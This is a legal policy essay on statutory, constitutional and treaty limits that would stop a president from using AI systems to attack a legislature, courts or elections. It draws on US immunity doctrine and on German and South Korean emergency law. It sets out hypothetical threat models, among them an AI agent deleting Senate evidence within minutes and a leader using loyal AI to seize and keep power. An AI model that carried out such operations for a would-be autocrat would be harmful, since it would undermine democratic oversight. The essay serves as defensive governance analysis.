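Rozenshtein describes an imagined cyber operation. At 3:47 a.m. a foreign AI probes the East Coast electrical grid. US Cyber Command's AI detects it 30 milliseconds later and chooses a counterattack in less than a second, using authority that officials delegated in advance. Three minutes after the probe, the US system has disrupted the attacker's military networks. An officer learns of the operation at 3:51 and the president at 7:30. Congressional leaders hear about it later that day from CNN.

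Suppose that the executive uses an equally fast system to destroy evidence on a Senate committee's server. The timetable below is invented, but its same-day hearing has a precedent. In the inspectors general case, the judge held a hearing at 4:30 p.m. on the day she received the emergency motion.

| Time | What happens | Minutes since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3:47 a.m. | The AI agent enters the server | 0 |
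| 3:50 a.m. | It has deleted the evidence and the connected backups | 3 |
| 8:00 a.m. | Staff notice that files are missing | 253 |
| 11:00 a.m. | Technicians trace the intrusion to a federal agency | 433 |
| 1:00 p.m. | The Senate's lawyers ask for an emergency order | 553 |
| 4:30 p.m. | A judge hears both sides | 763 |
| 6:00 p.m. | The judge orders the agency to stop | 853 |

The order comes more than 14 hours after the operation starts, about 284 times as long as the operation takes. Even a court that decided in ten minutes would be too late. The 14-hour estimate is optimistic, because tracing an intrusion can take weeks and the inspectors general waited 224 days from filing their suit to the September ruling.

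The safeguard therefore has to take effect before 3:47 a.m. Law-following AI might refuse the order, but the executive may have retrained the model. The statute should also require a hold that prevents the system from using tools that enter the Senate's network until the Senate consents or a judge issues a warrant. Someone outside the agency would keep the digital key needed to use those tools. A judge on night duty could answer an urgent request by telephone. The hold would not slow the counterattack in Rozenshtein's scenario, because its target is foreign. Offline backups that the executive cannot reach would make any deletion reversible.

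Courts can also review the standing instructions that govern when such a system may act, since officials have to write these before the operation. Courts may still be able to stop slower abuses, such as weeks of mass challenges to voter registrations, with an ordinary injunction.

### Punishment: what immunity protects

In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court divided a president's conduct into three tiers. Acts within his exclusive constitutional powers have absolute immunity from prosecution. Other official acts have at least presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that prosecution would pose no danger of intruding on the executive's authority and functions. Unofficial acts have no immunity. In deciding whether an act was official, judges may not consider the president's motive or call the act unofficial merely because it allegedly breaks a generally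 applicable law.

| What the president does | Likely tier | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the attorney general to have AI investigate senators who oppose him | Exclusive power | Absolute immunity, even if the investigation is a sham |
| Dismisses a defense secretary who refuses to attack the Senate's networks | Exclusive power | Absolute immunity for the dismissal |
| Orders a military AI system to cut off the Capitol's power during a vote | Disputed | At least presumptive immunity, unless a court finds the order plainly beyond his authority |
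| Presses the vice-president to use false AI findings to reject electoral votes | Other official act | Presumptive immunity |
| Has his campaign hire a firm whose AI hacks opposition legislators | Probably unofficial | Probably no immunity |

The revised prohibition applies to people who use public authority, but using that authority also makes a president's act look official. A prosecutor's best argument would be that immunity does not cover acts "manifestly or palpably beyond" the president's authority. The prohibition supports this argument because it names the president and forbids particular acts, so it is more than a generally applicable law. The drafter should strengthen the argument by stating that the president has no authority to order those acts. This could work for the attack on the Capitol's power supply, since Congress shares control over the armed forces, but no statute can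 take away one of the president's exclusive powers.

Prosecutors also cannot use testimony or private records of the president or his advisers that probe immune conduct. If the defense secretary refused the order and the president dismissed him for it, a jury might never hear about their conversation. The Justice Department maintains that it cannot prosecute a sitting president, and it dropped its remaining cases against Trump after he won the 2024 election. Most federal crimes must be charged within five years, so Congress should pause that deadline while a president is in office.

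### Pardons, impeachment and state prosecution

A president can pardon subordinates for federal crimes they have already committed, even before anyone charges them. He cannot pardon future crimes, but he can hint that a pardon will follow. In January 2025 Trump granted clemency to about 1,500 people charged over the attack on the Capitol. A president who relied on AI would need to protect far fewer accomplices, perhaps only a handful of engineers.

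Immunity and pardons do not prevent impeachment. The House can impeach by a simple majority, and the Senate can remove the president by a two-thirds vote. Senators may consider his motives and any evidence they like. In *Trump v. United States*, the Court also rejected the claim that a former president can be prosecuted only if the Senate has first convicted him. But the Senate has never convicted a president. In 2021 the House impeached Trump a week after the attack on the Capitol, and the Senate voted a month later, when he had already left office. The vote was 57–43, ten short of conviction. The Senate could not vote if an AI system kept senators from meeting.

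South Korea's constitution protects a sitting president from prosecution except for insurrection or treason. After President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, legislators got past soldiers into their chamber and voted against it within hours. Prosecutors charged him with insurrection the next month, while he was suspended but still formally in office. The exception allowed the charges, but the legislators could vote partly because many soldiers hesitated to stop them, and autonomous systems in the soldiers' place might not hesitate.

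American states can prosecute crimes that a presidential pardon does not cover. If a federal AI agent broke into a county's election database, for example, state computer-crime laws might apply. Federal officials charged under those laws could ask to move the case to federal court and argue that federal law authorised what they did. The Supreme Court accepted that argument in *In re Neagle* (1890), freeing a deputy marshal whom California had charged with murder for shooting a man while guarding a justice. A federal prohibition on attacking election offices would weaken this defence, because officials could no longer claim that federal law authorised the attack.

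A state would still struggle to convict a president. His immunity for official acts would probably apply, and state cases can fail for other reasons. Georgia charged Trump and 18 others in 2023 with trying to overturn its election result. An appeals court disqualified the original prosecutor over an appearance of impropriety, and her replacement dropped the case in November 2025.

### Companies and officials without immunity

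For now, a president still needs a developer to supply the model, a contractor to maintain it and officials to install it. None of them shares the president's immunity, and a pardon would not protect them from state charges or private lawsuits. A company's directors, insurers and lenders may refuse to risk ruinous damages on a president's promise of protection. Liability can therefore stop an operation before it starts, if the company's lawyers advise against helping.

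Private lawsuits matter most because they do not depend on the attorney general. Under the False Claims Act, an insider can sue a contractor that has defrauded the government and keep up to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Congress could require AI contractors to certify that their systems refuse the forbidden orders. An engineer who knew a certificate was false would have a financial reason to sue. But the Justice Department can ask a court to dismiss such a suit, and defendants argue that private enforcement violates the president's control of the executive branch.

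A president could try to restore developers' protection from liability through a 1958 law that lets agencies promise to cover contractors' losses from unusually hazardous work, so the AI statute should forbid such promises for the listed acts. An ordinary statute could not, however, prevent a later Congress from giving developers immunity for what they had already done. After the attacks of September 2001, telephone companies helped the government monitor communications without warrants, and their customers sued. Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity in 2008.

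## Choose between a statute, a constitutional amendment and a treaty

A later Congress can undo what an earlier one enacted, which is how the telephone companies escaped liability in 2008. Every limit in an ordinary AI statute has this weakness. A drafter can entrench a limit, which means making it harder to repeal than an ordinary law, by giving it a higher legal rank. But rules of higher rank need more votes to pass and keep mistakes in place for longer. Emergencies need separate attention, because a rule that no majority can repeal gives little protection if a president can suspend it by declaring a crisis.

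### Why ordinary laws do not bind the next legislature

An executive order can constrain the president's subordinates but not the president, who can issue and revoke it alone. He may not even need to revoke it. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed part of a secret Justice Department opinion, which held that a president who departs from an executive order has not violated it but has modified or waived it. Under that view, a president could depart from an order without telling anyone outside the government.

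A statute is safer because repealing it takes another statute, but Congress cannot make repeal any harder. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted the principle that a legislature may repeal whatever an earlier one had the power to pass. Each Congress gets its powers from the Constitution, and if one Congress could restrict repeal, voters would be electing later ones with less power. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the ban that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September would be permanent, but a later Congress could still repeal it, because a "permanent" statute is only one with no expiry date.

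If Congress required a two-thirds vote of each house to repeal an AI limit, a later Congress could remove both the requirement and the limit by simple majority. The Senate's filibuster protects existing statutes better, because in practice ending debate on most bills takes 60 of 100 votes. But a majority of senators can change how the Senate applies the filibuster, as they did for nominations in 2013 and 2017. Special voting rules are still worth having if they make a repeal slower and more conspicuous. Contracts can also make a repeal expensive. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings banks after a new law broke its contracts with them.

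Presidents have no general power to suspend statutes in an emergency, but many statutes contain waivers, and a broad emergency law may seem to override an older limit. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 addresses a similar problem by barring anyone from inferring permission for a war from a law that does not expressly give it. An AI statute could similarly state that no emergency power overrides it unless Congress refers to the AI statute by name.

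The UK Parliament cannot bind its successors either, but for a different reason. Congress works under a written constitution, whereas British courts recognise no law above an act of Parliament, so the latest act prevails. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 required two thirds of the House of Commons to agree to an early election. On 28 October 2019 the government fell short of that threshold. The next day the Commons passed a short bill that set an election date and needed only an ordinary majority.

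Since *Thoburn* (2002), British courts have treated a few acts as constitutional statutes, which a later act can repeal only in clear words. That status would protect an AI limit from accidental repeal, but not from a government determined to repeal it. Emergency law deserves more of a British drafter's attention, because the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make regulations that override almost any act of Parliament for up to 30 days. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses approve them. The 2004 act protects the Human Rights Act from such changes, and Parliament could give an AI limit the same protection.

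American states can pass their own limits without waiting for the federal government, but they can't regulate a federal agency's AI, and Congress can override their laws. *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to do so for many uses of AI. States have more control over their own officials, because under *Printz v. United States* (1997) the federal government cannot conscript state officers to run a federal programme. A state could forbid its registrars to remove voters on the word of a federal AI system, and a president could not simply order them to do it, although Congress could change the rules for congressional elections. If the state put this ban in its constitution, a later legislature could not repeal it alone, because every state except Delaware requires voters to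 approve amendments.

| Legal rank in the United States | Who must agree | Who can repeal it | Who can suspend it in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | The president | The president, perhaps in secret |
| Statute | Both houses and the president, or two thirds of both houses | The same | The president, if a statute lets him |
| Statute with special voting rules | As for any statute | As for any statute, because a later law can drop the special rule | The president, if a statute lets him |
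| State law | The state legislature and governor, or voters in some states | The state; Congress can override it within federal powers | The governor, if state law allows it |
| Constitutional amendment | Two thirds of both houses, then 38 states | Another amendment | Nobody, unless its text allows it |
| Treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators voting | In practice the president, by withdrawing | The government, where the treaty has an exemption |

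### The amendment route and the judges' route

If every member votes, proposing an amendment to the US Constitution takes 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators. Thirty-four states can also demand a convention to propose amendments, but this has never happened. Either way, 38 of the 50 states must ratify the amendment, so 13 can block it. Nearly all state legislatures have two chambers, and either chamber can stop its state from ratifying. The president has no part in the process. Overriding a veto also takes two-thirds of each house, so a Congress that can override one has the votes to propose an amendment, and the extra difficulty is getting the states to ratify it.

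Rozenshtein calls an amendment "unrealistic", noting that the last one dates from 1992 and that the parties are polarised. Even that date understates the difficulty, because Congress proposed the 1992 amendment, on its members' pay, in 1789. The last amendment that the states ratified promptly lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971. Ratification took 100 days, so the process can be quick when both parties agree.

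Rozenshtein finds it more promising for courts to reinterpret the existing Constitution. He suggests they could hold that the clauses giving the president the executive power and the duty to execute the laws do not stop Congress from regulating the executive's AI. They could require Congress to set clear standards for deploying AI instead of giving the president unlimited discretion. Or they could read the guarantee of due process as requiring transparent algorithms and meaningful human oversight.

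None of these needs the consent of 38 states, but each has a gap. The first only helps if Congress has passed a limit for courts to defend. Courts could use the second to strike down a vague statute that authorises too much, but not to limit powers a president claims directly from the Constitution. Due process protects a person whose life, liberty or property is at stake, so it would help a man whose benefits an algorithm cut off much more than a Senate committee whose files an AI agent deleted. Rozenshtein himself says that most judges do not understand AI well enough to constrain it. A later court can also abandon an interpretation without any legislature voting, as the Supreme Court did with a 91-year-old precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

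### Constitutional texts on AI

Legislators and campaigners have begun to draft constitutional language on AI, but almost none of it limits a head of government. Greece has gone furthest, with a government proposal that AI "must serve individual freedom and the wellbeing of society" so that the country reduces the risks and uses the benefits (translated in The Press Project's *New Democracy proposes changes to 30 constitutional articles*). The Star's *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis presented the revisions as a response to fears about AI's effect on democratic government and humanity.

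In September 2026, 161 members of the Greek parliament voted for the proposed constitutional amendment on AI, 95 voted against and 37 voted "present", according to Proto Thema's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση*. Greece amends its constitution over two parliaments. Because the proposal got fewer than 180 of 300 votes, it will need 180 in the parliament that Greeks elect next spring, as Fakti.bg's *Гръцкият парламент одобри на второ гласуване предложенията за конституционни промени* explains. It could still pass, because the 37 who voted "present" left open whether they would support it later.

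The current Greek text places a duty on a technology but does not name any office or forbid any act. Early in the debate, a commentator in the Greek newspaper To Vima objected that constitutions exist to structure power and constrain authority, and that nobody had explained what adding AI to one would mean. The next parliament will write the final wording and could still turn the text into a rule about what ministers may do.

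The American drafts concern other problems. A Minnesota bill of March 2026 proposed asking voters to declare that AI "does not have the right to free speech". Move to Amend's *Proposed Amendment to the Constitution* (2025), a federal amendment introduced in February 2025, would reserve constitutional rights for "natural persons only". Its supporters want to weaken corporations, but it would also help a president who wanted to punish a developer. If it had been in force, Anthropic could not have relied on the First Amendment in San Francisco.

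Private authors have also drafted texts. *Constitutional Amendment I*, by janewandersreflections, would bar courts from delegating judgment to AI, so it restricts judges and not the executive. *A Digital Bill of Rights for the States*, by Turner and Wood, offers a model amendment for state constitutions under which code could not carry the force of law. It focuses on the states because a right in fifty constitutions cannot be removed in one place. That reasoning is too optimistic about federal action, since valid federal law overrides all fifty.

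### Germany: parliament keeps sitting

Two thirds of both chambers can amend most of Germany's Basic Law, and they have done so more than 60 times since 1949. Article 79 does not mention AI, but it forbids any amendment that affects certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the separation of powers. A German chancellor with a two-thirds majority like Viktor Orbán's could therefore change a great deal, but an amendment that replaced the courts with an AI system under the chancellor's control would be void, provided that the Federal Constitutional Court could still rule on it.

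In December 2024 the German parliament also protected the Federal Constitutional Court by writing the number of judges, 16, and their twelve-year terms into the Basic Law. Until then a simple majority could have enlarged the court, as happened in Hungary. The rule that judges must be elected by a two-thirds majority remained in ordinary law.

Article 87a of Germany's Basic Law lets the government use the armed forces for purposes other than defence only where the Basic Law expressly permits it. The armed forces may fight organised, armed insurgents if the police cannot cope, but the government must stop using them if either chamber of parliament demands it. In 2013 the Constitutional Court ruled that only the whole cabinet, not the defence minister alone, can send them to deal with a disaster that affects several states, even when time is short. Article 87a restricts the use of "the armed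 forces" and not of soldiers, so it would probably cover an army's autonomous weapons. Like the American ban, it would not cover police drones.

Emergency rules added to Germany's Basic Law in 1968 make it hard for a government to govern without parliament. Declaring a state of defence normally takes two thirds of the votes in the Bundestag and the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states. If the Bundestag cannot meet, a joint committee of 48 members from both chambers takes over, but it cannot amend or suspend the Basic Law. During a state of defence, nobody may dissolve the Bundestag or impair the work of the Constitutional Court, and the two chambers can end the state of defence at any time. One drawback is that elections are delayed, because the members' terms run until six months after the emergency ends. Germany has never declared a state of defence, so these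 rules are untested.

### South Korea: six hours in December

Article 77 of South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law alone, but he must lift it if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demands it. This rule was tested on the night of 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and the 300-member Assembly needed 151 votes to make him lift it.

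| Approximate time | Event | Minutes since the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television | 0 |
| 11:00 p.m. | A military decree bans all political activity, including the Assembly's | 33 |
| 11:48 p.m. | Helicopters begin landing special forces at the Assembly | 81 |
| 12:34 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building | 127 |
| 12:48 a.m. | The Speaker opens the session | 141 |
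| 1:01 a.m. | Members vote 190–0 to demand an end to martial law | 154 |
| 4:30 a.m. | The cabinet approves lifting it | 363 |

The constitution set the threshold for the vote and required the president to comply, but everything else depended on what people did. Police let members through for about half an hour after eleven o'clock and then closed the gates again, so some members, including the Speaker, climbed the fence. If 40 of the 190 had stayed outside, the vote would have failed. Inside, staff piled up furniture to slow the soldiers down. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the door and drag the members out, which he did not do. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it found that the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens had resisted and because soldiers and police had carried out their orders passively.

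Remote voting would get around a blockade by soldiers or machines, but an attacker could cut the connection or forge votes. It would be better to change what happens if the Assembly cannot meet, as South Korean legislators have tried to do. In 2026 six parties proposed an amendment under which martial law would end if the Assembly rejected it or did not approve it within 48 hours, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea Parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*. A president could then no longer keep martial law in force by locking the members out, as he can now.

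Forty-eight hours is still a long time for fast AI systems, and they could keep acting on a decree after it expires. A legislature could therefore set the same deadline for the digital permits that let autonomous systems operate within the country.

The proposal still failed. It needed 191 votes from an Assembly that then had 286 members, but all 106 members of Yoon's former party boycotted the vote on 7 May, leaving at most 180. *Constitutional reform drive collapses amid filibuster standoff* (The Dong-Ilbo, 2026) reported that the party accused its opponents of forcing through a one-sided revision, and that the Speaker gave up the next day when the party threatened a filibuster. In November a new Speaker announced that the Assembly would lead another attempt, according to *National Assembly to lead constitutional revision, speaker says* (Park, 2026). One party was able to block an amendment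 less than two years after soldiers broke into parliament, so an American drafter should not count on a crisis to persuade 38 states to ratify one.

Two of Yoon's criminal cases show how a president can evade an emergency rule before anyone votes. South Korean law requires the cabinet to deliberate before the president declares martial law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026), Yoon called 11 members to his office and notified nine others too late or not at all, and several of those present testified that he just told them what he had decided. Requiring consent does little to restrain a leader who appoints the people giving it and can leave some of them out.

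In the other case, prosecutors accused him of sending drones to Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and give himself a reason for martial law. His lawyers said the flights were a response to balloons carrying trash from the North. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that an appeals court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026. AI would make a crisis easier to manufacture, since a cyberattack can be made to look foreign without sending anything across a border. Whoever votes on an emergency therefore needs to see the evidence for it and have someone independent examine it.

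### Treaties and European law

A treaty is a weak restraint on the executive in the United States, although in theory it could bind a head of government from outside. It needs the approval of two thirds of the senators voting. Under *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a statute to carry them out. A later statute also overrides a treaty in domestic law. Presidents claim the power to withdraw from treaties on their own, and when President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by senators in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). Congress has since required the Senate's consent, or a new statute, before a president can leave NATO. It could protect an AI treaty in the same way, but no court has tested the NATO rule.

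European Union law is stronger, because it overrides national law and no single government can repeal it. That would make it well suited to limiting prime ministers, but the EU's AI Act leaves out the most dangerous uses. It does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company operates them. Because of the word "exclusively", the act still covers police use of a system that an intelligence service shares with them. The member states would resist a wider rule, since the EU treaties leave national security to each of them. The act classifies AI meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, which does not ban the use but brings duties such as logging and human oversight once those provisions apply.

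The Council of Europe, a body of 46 countries separate from the EU, drew up the closest thing to an international rule against AI-enabled coups, its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 5 requires each party to take measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes, including the separation of powers and judicial independence. That covers most of what the revised prohibition covers, although "seek to" means that parties only have to try to prevent such use.

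A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and the party's own democratic institutions. A prime minister who had his intelligence service hack parliament could therefore hardly rely on that exemption. But the convention excludes national defence without any such condition, so he could avoid the convention by giving the job to the army instead.

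The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. It binds only those that ratify it, and it takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have done so. None had ratified it by mid-2025, and the Council's treaty register lists any later ratifications. Enforcement consists mainly of reports to a conference of the parties, and any party can leave on about three months' notice.

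### The case against entrenchment

Entrenchment also keeps mistakes in force. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and needed another amendment in 1933 to undo it. AI changes so quickly that an amendment defining dangerous systems by today's computing power would be out of date before enough states had ratified it. The people who write the rule in the 2020s also know less about AI than the voters who will later live under it, and they have no obvious right to bind those voters. A governing party can also use entrenchment to constrain its successors. Orbán's majority put many subjects into laws that only two thirds of parliament could change, so that his opponents would need more than an election victory to govern differently.

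An amendment would also give courts more power. Congress can correct the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" in the Anthropic case with one sentence, because the word is in a statute. If it were in an amendment, 38 states would have to ratify the correction. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects that legal doctrine may become brittle, and malleable in the hands of AI agents. This is a greater risk with an amendment, because a government could set thousands of agents to look for a reading that lets it do what it wants, and Congress couldn't close the loophole by itself.

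These objections are strong against an entrenched licensing system or a technical definition, but weaker against a short prohibition. Drafters can bar a president from using AI to shut down Congress without knowing how AI will develop. Omitting the prohibition could also do more harm than making it too broad. If it is too broad, the executive loses some useful tools until judges or voters correct it, but if a leader exploits its absence, there may be no free vote left to correct the mistake.

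Entrenching the rule but letting the executive suspend it in a crisis is a risky compromise. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), which discusses giving AI itself a role in government, cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency overrides tend to become normal and to grow. A rule against attacking the legislature also doesn't need an override, since no foreign threat requires such an attack.

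Scheduled review is a better way to correct errors. The constitution would state the principle, ordinary law would contain the definitions and technical duties, and the legislature would have to reconsider the ordinary law at fixed intervals. New York does something similar on a larger scale by asking its voters every 20 years whether to call a constitutional convention. If the legislature does nothing after a review, the old rules stay in force, whereas under a sunset clause the limit would expire, so a president could end it just by blocking the renewal.

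> **Illustration, constitutional clause**
>
> (1) No one exercising executive power may use an automated system to prevent a legislature, a court or an election authority of this country from doing its lawful work.
>
> (2) No emergency suspends this rule.
>
> (3) The legislature may enforce this rule by law. It shall review those laws at least every four years, and they remain in force until it changes them.

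A majority loyal to the president could still use subsection (3) to weaken the enforcement laws, but subsection (1) would survive, and a judge could apply it without those laws. The judge would also have to decide whether "prevent" covers an agency's AI that floods a court with arguable lawsuits and merely puts it a year behind. In the United States, Congress could not override the judges' answer by statute, because the Supreme Court held in *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997) that a power to enforce a constitutional right does not include a power to redefine it.

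## Pass the limits before the capability exists

Whatever a limit's legal rank, politicians have to agree to it, and some of them may one day hold the power it restricts. They should be easier to persuade while they don't know who that will be. The argument for acting early has three premises:

1. Before superhuman AI exists, no faction knows who will control it, so each has a reason to limit whoever does.
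2. Once a leader controls it, he has an interest in refusing limits, a veto to refuse them with, and perhaps AI that helps him avoid them.
3. Laws are hard to pass and hard to repeal, so a limit passed early will probably still be in force when the capability arrives.

If these premises hold, a legislature that waits for proof of the danger may be unable to act by the time it has the proof.

### Voting without knowing who will benefit

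Davidson and colleagues base their case for acting early on the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their place in society. They argue that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support strong protections behind such a veil, because someone else might be in a position to seize power. They hope that a consensus built today would let powerful people keep each other in check later.

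A rule can leave politicians unsure who will gain from a decision, even though they know who they are. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, calls such a rule a veil rule. For example, an official who regulates the stock market may have to put her assets in a blind trust, so that she can't tell which decision would make her richer. The US Constitution forbids Congress to punish people retroactively or to convict named people by statute, which pushes it towards general rules for the future. The 27th Amendment delays any change in members' pay until after the next House election, when some of those who voted for it may have lost their seats.

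If Congress limits presidential control of superhuman AI early, its members won't yet know which party's president will first command it. Even a party that expects to hold the presidency then may have reason to want limits. Suppose the party would lose L if its opponents had unchecked control of such AI, and gain G if its own leader did. It should want limits as long as its chance of holding the presidency at that time is below L / (L + G). If the loss would be four times as large as the gain, the party should want limits unless that chance is more than 80 percent.

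Party members may also gain less than they expect. Davidson and colleagues warn that a leader who had seized power with AI could replace all his human supporters, including his closest allies, with loyal AI systems.

Vermeule points out that veil rules reduce activity as well as bias. A politician who can't tell who would benefit from a law has less reason to spend a year fighting for it. He uses this to explain why the Constitution imposes more veil rules on Congress than on the president, since the framers feared that Congress would do too much and the president too little. An early AI limit has the same problem, because most politicians may have a mild reason to want it but hardly any may have a strong one.

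### After one leader has the capability

Limits are harder to pass once a president commands superhuman AI, because his party then knows who would lose from them and he has new ways to resist them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how the countries or companies that lead in AI could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance, partly by shaping regulation in their own favour. A regime's human supporters may waver, but it could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

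A lead can grow even when both sides follow the same growth curve. If two economies follow the curve e^(t²), with one a single time step ahead, the leading economy is e^(2t+1) times as large as the other. That is about 20 times as large at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. This is a toy example, and the branches of a government may not behave like rival economies. But if AI improved at an accelerating rate, a Congress whose tools were always a year behind the president's would be at a greater disadvantage each year.

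### Counting votes against a veto

Congress can override a veto if two thirds of the members voting in each chamber agree. If everyone votes, that means 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators, according to Outlook India's *Trump's Veto Powers* (2026). The chamber where the bill began votes first, and the other chamber considers the override only if it passes there. Neither chamber has to hold a vote, according to Outlook India's *Trump's ‘Mr Veto’ Strategy* (2026).

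A president who wants to repeal an existing limit has a much harder task. He needs a majority in both chambers, so 218 representatives can stop him, as can 41 senators while the filibuster survives or 51 without it. If the president is opposed, supporters of a new limit need 290 representatives and 67 senators to override his veto, while supporters of an existing limit may need only 41 senators to keep it. This difference is the best reason to act early, because it doesn't depend on any forecast about AI.

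| Override vote | House | Votes needed | Senate | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution, November 1973 | 284–135 | 280 | 75–18 | 62 | Became law |
| Ending the border emergency, March 2019 | 248–181 | 286 | No vote | None | Veto stood |
| Defense policy act, December 2020 to January 2021 | 322–87 | 273 | 81–13 | 63 | Became law |

In February 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency at the Mexican border to spend more on a wall than Congress had approved. The House voted 245–182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59–41, with 12 Republicans in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. The House then fell 38 votes short of an override, so the emergency continued. Congress passed a second resolution that autumn, and Trump vetoed it too.

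The law behind those votes also shows how an early limit can weaken. As written in 1976, it let the two chambers of Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* invalidated that procedure, Congress replaced it in 1985 with a resolution that the president can veto. In his October 2025 lecture, Rozenshtein counted more than 40 national emergencies still in force. Resolutions to end an emergency, withdraw forces from hostilities or overturn a regulation can avoid the filibuster, but half of Trump's first-term vetoes were of such resolutions, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says he will be ‘Mr Veto’*.

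The War Powers Resolution of 1973 is the main example of Congress limiting a president against his will. It generally requires him to withdraw forces from hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves the operation. President Nixon vetoed it on 24 October 1973, four days after the Saturday Night Massacre, and Congress overrode the veto two weeks later with support from 86 House Republicans. Even then, the override would have failed if five representatives had switched sides. An unpopular war and a worsening scandal had weakened Nixon, and a president with superhuman AI might never be that weak.

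### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. By 4 December they had 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with runoffs for the last two seats due in Louisiana on 12 December (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). They will hold the Senate by 56 to 44 from 3 January 2027 (The Rio Times, 2026, *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers*).

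These majorities let Democrats set the agenda and investigate the executive, and a veto cannot stop an investigation. But Democrats need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto with everyone voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and 30 Republican representatives, or 28 representatives if Democrats win both runoffs. In 2019, 12 Republican senators voted to end the border emergency, and 14 Republican representatives voted to override the veto. The same number of Republican votes would be enough for an override in the new Senate, but only about half the number required in the House.

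Trump said before the election that he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, though he later suggested he might work with Democrats on healthcare. *The new battle for Congress* (Lotz, 2026) quotes political scientist Jonathan Lewallen, who thinks veto threats may become less effective over time. The administration might then let some bills become law without Trump's signature, which happens ten days after he receives them, excluding Sundays, if Congress is in session. A short ban on using AI to attack Congress might become law that way, because either signing or vetoing it would embarrass a president.

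Democrats might prefer to wait until 2029, when they could control the presidency as well as both chambers and so avoid a hostile veto. But they would then be limiting their own president, and if the timing argument is right, they would be less willing to do that. In 2027 they will not have enough votes on their own, but they will have a better reason to seek Republican support, because neither party will know who will win in 2028.

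### The present executive already uses these systems

Republicans can already see that a limit would first bind a president of their own party. The Pentagon's staff use leading commercial models every day, and none of Rozenshtein's five mechanisms requires superhuman AI. A limit that took effect in 2027 would apply to Trump for up to two years. Democrats introduced the main military AI bills of 2026, as one would expect if each party already knew which side the limits would restrict.

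The case for passing limits early concerns superhuman AI, which nobody yet holds. Trump's term ends in January 2029 and the Constitution bars him from being elected again, while a senator elected in November 2026 will serve until 2033. Some senators do think that far ahead. In 2019 Marco Rubio voted against Trump's border emergency because a later president might use the same tactic to impose the Green New Deal, a Democratic climate plan. But Thom Tillis, another Republican senator, made a similar argument in a newspaper article, then voted with Trump after Republican voters threatened to replace him.

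This reply works for limits on future presidents with more capable systems, but it is weak for limits on the current executive's use of AI, which require ordinary bargaining or a veto override. It will also get weaker as the government acquires better systems. The Lawfare agenda therefore calls for a legal framework to be in place before the executive branch deploys AI at scale. But it also predicts that Congress will struggle to defend its own powers, because its members are divided by party while the executive can act as one.

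### Early definitions may miss the technology

In 1973 Congress wrote the War Powers Resolution to cover "hostilities", which then usually meant soldiers in combat. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya, which included drone strikes, did not amount to hostilities after the first weeks, partly because American forces faced little danger. The operation continued past the resolution's 60-day limit without Congress's approval. An AI law that described only today's chatbots could similarly fail to cover later systems.

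A superintelligence ban pending in both chambers of Congress would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists, according to Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. OpenAI probably passed that threshold with GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the limit would come after the first systems it covers. Landes adds that the bill still needs a definition of superintelligence that would hold up in court.

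As with entrenchment, this objection is weak against a short prohibition and stronger against technical duties. A legislature should therefore put the details of testing and reporting in a schedule that it can amend without reopening the prohibition. It will probably still have to amend the schedule several times, and a president can veto each amendment.

### Reform usually follows abuse

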